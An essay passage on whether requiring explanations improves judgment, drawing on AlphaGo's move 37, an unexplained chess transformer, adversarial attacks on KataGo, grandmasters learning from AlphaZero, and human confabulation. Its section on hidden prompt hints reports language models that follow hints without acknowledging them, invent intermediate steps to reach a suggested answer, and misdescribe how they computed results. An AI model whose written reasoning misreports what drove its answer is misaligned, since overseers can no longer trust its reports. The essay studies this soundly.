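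Those models are now old, and results from later ones are more mixed. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025), models had to work out hidden rules in games such as chess and blackjack. Most were over 90% accurate on the ordinary rules. On one special chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the corresponding reasoning models scored below 25%.

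Stronger models seem to benefit more from reasoning. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and models on sentences so confusing that people averaged 28.3%. Reasoning lowered the scores of the weaker DeepSeek and Qwen models but raised those of the larger ones, and GPT-5 reached 88.9% with reasoning. On garden-path sentences such as "the old man the boat", which lead readers to a wrong first interpretation, reasoning still often lowered scores, although GPT-5 improved a lot.

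Even in 2026, reasoning didn't help on every task. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended reasoning helped with questions about what a speaker really meant but hurt on some questions about simple physics, where models changed a correct first answer to a wrong one. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that on tasks about the letters in words, reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B less accurate in some tests and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. Both are much smaller than the leading models, so these results can't show how the strongest systems of late 2026 would do on the tasks that Liu and colleagues used.

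How a model reasons may matter as much as how capable it is. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on questions about what other people believe, and found that they often started from the answer options and tried to justify one of them. They did better when they had to reason first and only then match their conclusion to an option. The laboratory head could do something similar by writing down what a good project would need before she opens any proposals, when she has no favourite to defend.

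### Novel proposals and research funders

Some evidence comes from grant review. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 research proposals on a medical topic to each of 142 reviewers. They measured novelty by how unusual each proposal's combination of subject keywords was. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

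The penalty for novelty is what we would expect if reviewers find familiar ideas easier to defend. But every reviewer gave scores under the same conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that having to account for their judgments caused it. Boudreau and colleagues also didn't have outcomes for the proposals. Very novel ideas may fail more often, in which case some penalty would be correct.

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney used internal records from ARPA-E, a US agency that funds high-risk energy research, to study what happens when programme directors can overrule reviewers. The directors often passed over proposals with higher average scores and were relatively willing to fund ones that had divided the reviewers. The funded projects that a strict ranking would have excluded did about as well as the others on early measures of success.

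If review scores predict success at all, the directors must have noticed something that made up for the lower scores. But the scores may barely predict which fundable projects will succeed, in which case the directors could have done as well by choosing among them at random. Either way, a director can overrule a score and still have reasons. A director who knows that a sceptical reviewer misunderstood the chemistry can say so, even if the average score can't reflect it. The agency measured results only for projects it funded, so nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals that the directors rejected would have turned out.

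## Strong but unexplained moves in Go and chess

In board games, unlike in grant programmes, people can find out how a rejected option would have done, because every game ends with a clear result and a computer can return to any position and try a different move. The best-known example of a strong choice that experts couldn't justify when they saw it also comes from a board game.

On 10 March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the second of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally next to a white one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players normally make this move, called a shoulder hit, closer to the edge, because on the fifth line it lets the opponent take a wide strip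 of territory along the side.

Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, mistook the move for a transmission error, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post from the time of the match. He thought a more normal move would have supported Black's stones in the lower right. The blogger first thought it was a beginner's move. Lee left his chair and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and later won the match four games to one.

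Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher and strong amateur player, put AlphaGo's stones on the board. If DeepMind had told him to play only moves that an expert in the room could justify, he would have rejected move 37 and played something like Redmond's suggestion. People who think that requiring reasons harms research judgment can argue that the same rule does the same harm in a laboratory. The laboratory's best project may look like a mistake to every expert it asks, and under this rule it will choose a normal project instead.

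### How AlphaGo chose the move

AlphaGo combined two kinds of neural network with a search, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, explain. The policy network gives each possible move a probability. It learned from the games of human experts, so the probability is roughly an estimate of how likely a strong human would be to play the move. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The search then plays out possible continuations, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

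Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average score of the positions the move has led to so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of continuations searched from this position, n is the number of those that began with the move, and c is a constant.

Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. The formula shows how a search can still reach such a move. With c = 1 and a million continuations, the second term for a move the search hasn't tried yet is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. For a popular move with P = 0.3 that the search has already tried 600,000 times, it is only 0.0005. In a balanced position, that difference is enough for the search to try the unusual move once. The term shrinks as n grows, so the search keeps returning to the move only if the resulting positions score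 well. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it tried most often.

Redmond gave a similar account the next day in the American Go E-Journal. A DeepMind programmer had looked through the files and found that move 37 was on the edge of the search until analysis of the variations made it the first choice. So AlphaGo played the move because analysis reversed a strongly unfavorable initial evaluation, not on a hunch. The laboratory head may likewise change her mind when she writes down who would use each project.

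### The searched lines as reasons

A line from the search has some qualities of a good rationale. It amounts to a claim such as "if Black plays here, White will probably defend there, and Black will then be slightly ahead". A strong player can check each step and object that White has a better reply. The lines also helped determine which move was chosen.

A chess line that ends in checkmate needs no further support. In the middle of a Go game, however, a line stops long before the end of the game, at a position that the program's value network scores as, say, "55% for Black." The line doesn't show why the position deserves that score, so the case for the move still depends on the network's evaluation.

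The part of move 37 that most needs explaining is its score. The main developer of KataGo, a later and stronger Go program, discussed the move in a comment on the online post *what was so great about move 37*. He thinks the likely continuations are obvious to a good player and there is no hidden tactic to find. The hard part, in his view, is judging whether the resulting shapes will be helpful over the next 50 to 100 moves. He also reports that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. AlphaGo needed a search to overcome what it had learned from humans, but a program trained on its own games can suggest the move immediately.

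Search still matters because, according to the developer, the networks often propose moves that look right but lose to a precise tactical reply, and the search filters these out. A laboratory's nearest equivalent is a pilot experiment, which can show that an idea fails without anyone having to explain why it seemed promising. AlphaGo's success is at least as much a reason to require such checks as a reason not to require explanations.

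### Grandmaster chess without search

A chess model that never looks ahead is a purer case of judgment without reasons. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, the strongest chess engine of the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15.3 billion labels, to predict the label from the position and the move. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the highest. Training a model to judge research from labels alone would produce a similar kind of judge.

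The model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 at fast chess against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have done this by memorising them. A judge can therefore be very strong without producing reasons, even in a game people associate with calculation.

However, the model's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several causes, including occasional tactical mistakes that programs may punish more severely than people do. In their tournament, the model rated 412 points below the Stockfish setting that had supplied its labels, so it would be expected to score about 9% against that setting. The tournament also included AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero rated 2470 with a search of 400 continuations per move, and its value network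 alone rated 1992, so the version with search would be expected to take about 94% of the points against the network alone.

The model also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all looked certain to win, it could keep switching between plans and make no progress. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a rule that let Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all scored above 99%. A laboratory that picks each month's work by an unexplained score could have the same problem, because it can follow the scores without keeping to a plan.

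Although the model doesn't search, it learned from an engine that does. Its quick judgments compress about 8,864 days of explicit calculation on a single processor. An experienced researcher's hunch may likewise come from arguments she once worked through slowly. If so, the hunch succeeds partly because of that earlier reasoning. The strongest chess programs still search during play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

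### What the filter would have cost

Blocking only move 37 would have hurt AlphaGo very little. KataGo's developer says that modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes around the move, and that both players had other options about as good. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Move 37 was still a good move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one exchange of stones first and then played the same move.

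The filter would weaken AlphaGo far more if Huang applied it to every move. The developer describes modern programs as constantly suggesting moves very slightly better than the ones professionals would consider. If the filter lost a tenth of a point on each of 100 moves, it would lose ten points over the game, more than the 7.5 points White received in this match for moving second. AlphaGo would have played roughly as well as the experts who approved its moves. This is a better version of the argument than the story of a single brilliant move, and it also applies to a laboratory that makes many small choices.

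The case against requiring explanations works only if the judge is better than the people who review her reasons, and a surprising move doesn't show that she is. In the fourth game Lee played a surprising move, move 78, which Google also rated at 1 in 10,000, and he went on to win. Garlock (2016) reports in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* that the next day Redmond was convinced the move didn't actually work. It had somehow prompted a fatal mistake by AlphaGo, which the DeepMind team was still trying to understand. A spectator who had learned from game two to trust AlphaGo's strange moves would also have trusted it in game four, which it lost.

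Huang had good reason to place the stone at move 37 because of AlphaGo's record, rather than anything about the move itself. AlphaGo had beaten the European champion 5–0 and had beaten Lee the day before. A laboratory can likewise act on an unexplained preference when the judge has a comparable record. Few researchers can build one, because research lacks the quick, clear feedback that reliable intuition depends on.

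### How much a judge can learn from outcomes

AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it needed about 20 million games to play chess at a superhuman level and about 44 million to beat Stockfish. A judge of research trained on outcomes has between a few thousand and several hundred thousand labels to learn from, and many of them are wrong about which idea was better.

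Noise widens the gap. If chance reverses one recorded outcome in five, each comparison carries at most 1 − H(0.2) = 0.28 bits of information about which idea was better, where H is the entropy of the error in bits. A clean comparison can carry up to one bit, so 6,000 noisy comparisons hold about as much information as 1,700 clean ones, and 500,000 about as much as 139,000. Game results are noisy too, because a player can make a bad move and still win. But unlike a laboratory, which can't rerun its field, a program can play millions more games until such accidents average out.

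The chess model gives a rough idea of how much data unexplained judgment may need. When Ruoss and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 games, which would give roughly 15 million labelled moves, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to overfit. They did not overfit with 100,000 games. A model that judges research can manage with far fewer labels because it usually starts as a language model already trained on a great deal of scientific writing. This makes it less like AlphaZero, because much of what it learned came from text in which researchers gave their reasons.

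The labels also differ in coverage, because Stockfish scored every legal move, including those no player had chosen, while records of research leave out the projects that nobody ran. Those are the projects for which people invoke move 37.

The rules of Go and chess also stay the same. AlphaZero's design could learn Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but it had to learn each one separately. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Research fields do change, though less abruptly than a switch from chess to Go. A judge that learned from years when new point-cloud networks did well may keep favouring them after the field has moved on, and without a stated reason nobody can tell that its preference depends on conditions that have ended.

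The analogy is strongest where research gives a clear result, as a game does. A team that tunes models can run a small experiment overnight, and a computer can check a proof that no person understands. In such cases there is little need to ask why the idea seemed good. The analogy is much weaker for choosing a five-year programme, which can't be tested so quickly.

### Superhuman programs that lose to a simple trick

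A judge that doesn't explain its judgments can have serious blind spots, even with fixed rules and millions of games to learn from. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program isn't good at Go in general, but it gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

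One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The attacker could still win even when KataGo searched ten million positions for each move, probably because the search relies on the same network to score the positions it reaches. If the network misjudges the ring in every line, searching more lines repeats the mistake. A colleague who shares all of the laboratory head's assumptions would be a poor critic for the same reason.

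KataGo's developers then added positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move. After the developers trained KataGo on examples of that attack as well, the researchers trained another attacker, which built a larger ring. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The defences helped, since the original attack had won more often against the undefended program, but they mostly taught KataGo to handle the particular rings it had seen. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can apply the same reasoning to the next, and the researchers describe the shapes in these attacks as easy for a human to handle correctly.

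A written rationale would probably have helped here. If KataGo had been required to support each move with claims such as "this group can't be captured", an amateur could have found the false one. By objecting only when he could demonstrate a capture, he would easily have met the break-even condition for critics, even against a superhuman player.

On the other hand, the researchers found the flaw by training an opponent to look for weaknesses, not by demanding reasons for KataGo's moves. People had studied its games for years without noticing the flaw. A laboratory could test an outcome-trained judge in the same way, by rewarding someone for writing worthless proposals that score well. This would be worth doing because applicants who learn what scores well will have the same incentive.

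### What people could explain afterwards

"Nobody could explain it" can mean that nobody had an explanation when the move was played, or that no explanation is possible. The first is true of Move 37, but Go players disagree about whether the second is.

Explanations began to appear within a day. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, connected the move with two earlier ones that had also looked odd, moves 15 and 29. AlphaGo had played move 15 sooner than a professional would, and the shoulder hit made all these stones work together. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* points out that the stone also had influence towards the centre and the top, and that Lee felt he had to defend the top instead of securing the side. In September, DeepMind published commentaries on the whole match by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten, and two top professionals. According to Garlock (2016),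 in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*, they had access to AlphaGo's assessments of the positions.

Some of AlphaGo's other novelties were easy to explain. Players had long considered early corner invasions a mistake because the textbook sequence gives the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, explain that AlphaGo leaves out the last few exchanges of that sequence. AlphaGo still gains territory, but it gives away less influence and can finish the sequence later. At least one professional had already tried this in an official game.

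KataGo's developer doubts that anything similar is possible for move 37. He thinks the move depends on an overall feeling for which positions are preferable, so a verbal explanation would satisfy curiosity without helping anyone play. Professionals today may well have better intuitions about such moves, but he attributes this mostly to practice against programs, not to reasons they could state. The existing explanations give him some support. "It has influence towards the centre" is also true of many bad moves, so Lee couldn't have used it to decide where to play.

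The post he was commenting on is more hopeful. Its author suspects that requiring AI systems' strategies to meet some minimum standard of explainability need not be a large handicap, because people have usually been able to understand such strategies once somebody explained them. The size of the handicap depends largely on how much time there is to produce an explanation. Huang would have needed a justification within minutes, and the professionals' commentaries took six months. A laboratory choosing a project for the next few years can usually wait a few weeks, so a filter would handicap it less than it would have handicapped AlphaGo.

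### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A good way to test whether people can understand an unexplained judgment is to see whether it helps them choose better in a new case. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to AlphaZero's chess. Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched for directions in the space of these numbers that distinguish the plans AlphaZero chooses from those it passes over, using as few of the numbers as possible. They called each direction a concept, and kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that contained information missing from human games.

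Four grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts each. Next they saw AlphaZero's solutions and the main lines from its search. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

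With 12 to 16 puzzles per stage, this is about 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. The new puzzles may have been easier, and there was no comparison group that skipped the lesson, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Nobody gave the grandmasters an explanation in words, but they could often supply one themselves. In one position a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then brought it back. Once the grandmaster had seen the lines, he could explain that this was clever because the advanced pawn gave White something to attack. So the searched lines worked as reasons, at least for a reader who knew enough to interpret them.

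Other concepts were harder to learn. One involved giving up material and the king's safety to gain space, and a grandmaster who had found the right move before the lesson missed a similar one afterwards. Schut and colleagues also noticed that in the final stage grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose another. They suspect that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. A laboratory head who has to defend her choice of project may likewise pick a familiar one, even after she has seen the merits of an unfamiliar one.

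The study suggests an alternative to asking for a rationale when a researcher has a good record but can't state her reasons. Her colleagues could look at 20 pairs of past proposals with her preferences marked, then try to predict her preferences for 20 new pairs. If their predictions improve, she is following a pattern that they can learn and may eventually be able to describe. The pattern could still be a prejudice or a fashion, which colleagues could learn just as easily. The grandmasters knew from AlphaZero's results that its moves were worth learning, but a laboratory would need to check the researcher's preferences against how the projects turned out.

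## Reasons invented after the decision, and whether they still help

After seeing AlphaZero's bishop moves, a grandmaster could explain why they were clever, and other players could use his explanation, but it didn't describe how AlphaZero had chosen them. People and language models often explain their own choices in the same way. A post-hoc rationalization is a rationale that someone writes to support a decision they have already made for other reasons. A faithful rationale reports the considerations that produced the decision. If the laboratory head prefers PU-Net because she read its proposal last, but writes that she prefers it because the method is new, her rationale is unfaithful even though the method is new.

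An unfaithful rationale doesn't show why she chose PU-Net, but it may still contain something true and useful about the project. So it could improve her judgment, depending on how she and her colleagues use it.

### People who misreport their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had made a difference when the interviewer asked about it directly.

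In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the related pairs doubled the frequency of answers like "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. These statements may well have been true, but they don't explain why students who had learned the pairs named Tide more often.

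Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies don't show how often people misreport their reasons for ordinary choices. They also admit that most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, though participants typically claimed to have been affected by them. We would expect this if people work out their reasons from general ideas about what ought to matter, much as an outsider would.

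*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study, and that introspection is about the process of deciding, not the psychological causes behind it. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help a funder who wants to know whether the laboratory head would have chosen differently if the proposals had arrived in another order.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and in some rounds the researchers secretly presented the other face as the chosen one. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants missed most of these swaps and gave reasons for picking a face they had rejected. These reasons did not differ significantly from reasons for real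 choices on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotionality.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports evidence, partly from pupil size, that many participants detect a false outcome without saying so. Some of the invented reasons may have been a way of playing along. The laboratory head would also notice if someone swapped two proposals she had studied for a week. But these experiments still show that people can easily produce a reason on request, and that a reader may find it hard to tell an invented reason from a real one.

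### Hidden hints in a model's prompt

An experimenter can change one thing in a language model's prompt, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the written reasoning mentions the change. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

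In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason before answering by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C". The models usually adopted the suggested answer, but Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, put the figure for the same study at under 20%. On either account, most of the rationales left out something that had helped determine the answer. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Reasoning that omits a hint may still report other considerations correctly.

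In a few cases, researchers have traced what happened inside a model. In one, they gave Claude a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Claude worked backwards from the 4, inventing an intermediate value of 0.8 to make the calculation come out right. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a stored pattern for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description didn't match what it had done, but the method is correct and a child could learn addition from it, whereas the trigonometry rationale would only have misled a reader.

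### Answers fixed before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues tested whether a model's answer is already settled when it starts to write its reasons. They gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded each model's internal activity just before the reasoning began. They averaged this activity over the questions the model later answered "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. To predict a model's answer to a new question, they measured how closely its activity lined up with that difference.

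The table shows the results for one of the larger models, Gemma 2 9B. The last column gives the probability that a random "yes" question scored higher than a random "no" question, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Predictability of the answer beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
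| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

On tasks where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the model's answer was almost completely predictable before the reasoning began. In logical deduction, where reasoning helped most, the answer was less predictable, which suggests that the model worked part of it out while writing. So a chain of thought is probably more faithful on problems that the model can't solve without one.

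The researchers could also change a model's answer by pushing its activity towards the opposite one. In some cases the reasoning then changed to fit the new answer. For example, one model supported its answer about a sentence on Lionel Messi with the false claim that he is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct but the answer didn't follow from it. The one reasoning model they tried was hard to steer, so these results may not apply to the systems that laboratories now use.

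Another of their experiments is more worrying for anyone who writes reasons down, because it suggests that bad reasons can change answers that didn't depend on reasons. Replacing the models' reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. But on the anachronism questions, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the correct answers for every model. A laboratory head who rereads her invented reasons a month later could likewise talk herself out of a good choice that never depended on them.

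Reasoning may also be least likely to correct a mistake when the model is most confident in it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured how strongly small models favoured an answer before reasoning. On common-sense questions, when Mistral-7B was more confident beforehand, its reasoning was shorter, and it argued less against the alternatives and supported its first answer more often.

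*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared the internal features that five models used when they answered directly and after reasoning. Removing the features common to both made the answer much less probable, while removing the same number of other features made little difference. So the reasoning did draw on concepts that supported the direct answer, although the models didn't put all of them into words. The study covered only questions on which the direct and reasoned answers agreed.

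Faithful reasoning also tends to go with correct answers. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled each of more than 1,000 chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Of the 794 labelled faithful, 76% ended in the right answer, compared with 48% of the 389 labelled unfaithful. But the experts judged from visible signs such as skipped steps, so their labels partly reflect how good the reasoning looked. Hard questions may also produce both wrong answers and muddled reasons. The figures therefore don't show that a judge who reported her real reasons would become more accurate.

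### Something for other people to criticise

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. Persuading someone requires reasons for one's own side, so people are good at finding those and poor at finding objections to them. They judge other people's arguments more critically. If this is right, rationalizing works badly for someone deciding alone but can work well in a group, where other people supply the objections.

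Their evidence includes a well-known puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of 32 students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six.

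If each member of a group had a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, and anyone who solved it always convinced the others, a group of five would have a 38% chance of solving it (1 − 0.91⁵) and a group of six a 43% chance. The groups did much better than this, so some probably reached the answer through the discussion itself.

Other people can check a stated reason even if it isn't what led to the decision. Someone may have picked the 4 card just because the rule mentions even numbers, and then made up a justification. Another member of the group can still point out that a consonant on the back wouldn't break the rule. If the laboratory head writes that nobody has tried a neural network on this problem, a colleague can name a paper that did, whatever really drew the head to the project.

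However, anyone who hears the right argument about the cards can see that it is right, and few arguments about research projects are like that. In the discussions that Baig and colleagues recorded, misreadings and unfamiliar papers caused only about a quarter of the disagreements.

Criticising an invented reason can also leave a bad decision unchanged or overturn a good one. Since the laboratory head didn't choose PU-Net for the reason she gave, she may lose the argument, feel as sure as before and write a different reason. Or she may give up a sound hunch because she defended it badly. Suppose critics refute half of her reasons, equally often for right and wrong choices, and she switches to the other option whenever they do. She will then be right 50% of the time, however good her hunches are. Criticism of invented reasons improves her choices only if good choices are easier to defend than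 bad ones.

### Principles that bind the next choice

A reason can improve later decisions even if it played no part in the original one. Suppose the laboratory head chooses Open3D because she likes its leader, but justifies the choice by writing that the laboratory should prefer projects that more people will use. A year later she wants to back a friend's project, which has few potential users. If she has to follow her stated principle, she must choose a project with more potential users instead. If she would choose the better project 65% of the time by following the principle and only 50% of the time by following her friendships, the principle raises her chance of choosing the better project by 15 percentage points.

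Courts work partly like this, since a published ruling can bind later judges regardless of what led the first judge to the verdict. The idea also fits the studies Dawes reviewed, in which a formula could outperform a person without describing how that person thought.

But the principle is no more likely to be true because it fits her decision, since she invented it to fit. If she had picked PU-Net, she might have written that the laboratory should prefer new methods, and committed herself to a worse rule. Before she commits to a principle, she should at least check it against other projects whose outcomes she knows.

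The principle must also be hard to avoid. Suppose she can appeal to any of five respectable principles, and each is equally likely to favour either project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one supports the project she already likes is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, so she can nearly always cite a principle for doing what she wants. To limit her, the laboratory would have to make her apply the same principle each time, or count how many of the five favour each project.

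### Turning instinct into usable belief

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that rationalization can help people even if they never share their reasons. In *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020), he notes that much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which often work well without any reasoning. An infant who crawls to an edge pulls back by instinct, without any belief about heights. If the infant then explains this by a belief that heights are dangerous, it has invented what Cushman calls a "useful fiction". The explanation is wrong about why the infant pulled back, but the belief is true and will be useful later.

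A belief is useful in more situations than an instinct, because people can combine it with other things they know. Suppose a laboratory head always feels reluctant about proposals that depend on another group's unreleased data, a habit she picked up from years of delays without thinking about it. When a funder asks why she turned one down, she writes that such data usually arrive late. She formed this belief after deciding, so it can't have caused her decision, but it is probably true. She can now ask for a written promise of the data, warn a student, or look up how long past projects waited.

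The argument depends on where the habit came from. Cushman accepts that rationalizing would do harm if our actions came only from sound reasoning or from error. Someone who believes the cookies are in the kitchen but walks into the living room by mistake shouldn't conclude that the cookies are in the living room. A habit that a researcher learned from hundreds of quick experiments probably contains good information, but a taste for whatever her field currently admires may not. If she rationalizes that taste, she comes to believe something because it is fashionable.

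The right belief is also harder to extract from a choice of project than from an infant's retreat. Two projects differ in dozens of ways, and the laboratory head can't tell from her instinct, even a good one, which difference prompted it. She will probably name whichever is easiest to describe. She would be more likely to find the right one by comparing many of her choices than by explaining each one as she made it.

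Other psychologists dispute Cushman's account. Thomas and Sarnecka reply that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. For example, someone who overrates a project she can no longer abandon could benefit because she would work harder on it, but overrating it would not help her choose the next one. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions the evidence that people rationalize as much as the theory assumes.

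### Rationales as training material

In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues proposed STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), a way around the shortage of good examples of reasoning. A language model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question in a set with known answers, and they kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on the reasoning they had kept and repeated the process.

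The model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense when its training included reasoning written from known answers, and 68.8% when it didn't. Training on answers alone gave 60.0%. So the rationalizations added a small benefit, probably because they let the model learn from questions it couldn't yet solve.

A recent study is less encouraging. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, had a large model write reasoning for 100,000 user questions while it could see a good answer to each. They trained smaller models on the result and tested them on competition mathematics (AIME) and difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond). In the last column, the large model first wrote an outline.

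| Model and test | Before training | After training on reasoning written backwards | After training with outlines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.0 | 33.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 58.1 | 49.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, mathematics | 73.3 | 56.7 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, science | 64.1 | 60.6 | 65.2 |

Peng and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the training questions, which contained little mathematics at this level. They didn't report how training on ordinary reasoning for the same questions would have affected these two tests, so it's hard to say how much of the harm came from working backwards. They did make that comparison on ArenaHard, a test with open-ended questions, where models trained on backward reasoning scored slightly lower than models trained on ordinary reasoning (44.0 versus 45.2).

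Peng and colleagues think the problem is that a writer who can see the answer reasons straight towards it, confidently and without exploring. A model that learns this style does badly when it doesn't already know the answer. When they told the writer to hide the answer, its reasoning shared slightly fewer words with the answer, but seeing the answer had more influence on each next word. They compare this to trying not to think of a white bear.

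The outlines worked better. They listed each kind of step, such as planning, inferring or checking, and its purpose, but left out its result. A laboratory could review finished projects in a similar way. Before anyone explains why Open3D succeeded, the group could list the questions the original decision had to settle, such as who would use the library and who would maintain it. Otherwise the group's notes are likely to make the success look obvious, and students who learn from them may expect the next choice to be obvious too.

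Noisy outcomes would also cause a problem for a model that judges research. Suppose a developer has 6,000 past comparisons and chance has reversed the outcome of one in five. A model that writes reasons for the recorded outcomes will then produce 1,200 arguments for the worse idea, and they may be as fluent as the rest. Training by reward doesn't require these written arguments, but the model's reasoning can deteriorate during training, as it did in one of the models that Mule and colleagues trained.

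### A filter that fluent writers can pass

If people can invent convincing reasons for nearly anything, requiring a convincing explanation will rule out very little. Suppose 100 ideas reach a laboratory, 30 of them good, and the laboratory considers only those with a convincing case. If someone can make a convincing case for 90% of the good ideas and 60% of the bad ones, 27 good ideas and 42 bad ones pass. The share of good ideas rises from 30% to 27/69, or 39%.

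Now suppose that better writers, or a language model, can make a convincing case for 99% of the good ideas and 95% of the bad ones. An idea that passes then has only a 31% chance of being good, so the laboratory learns almost nothing from all that writing.

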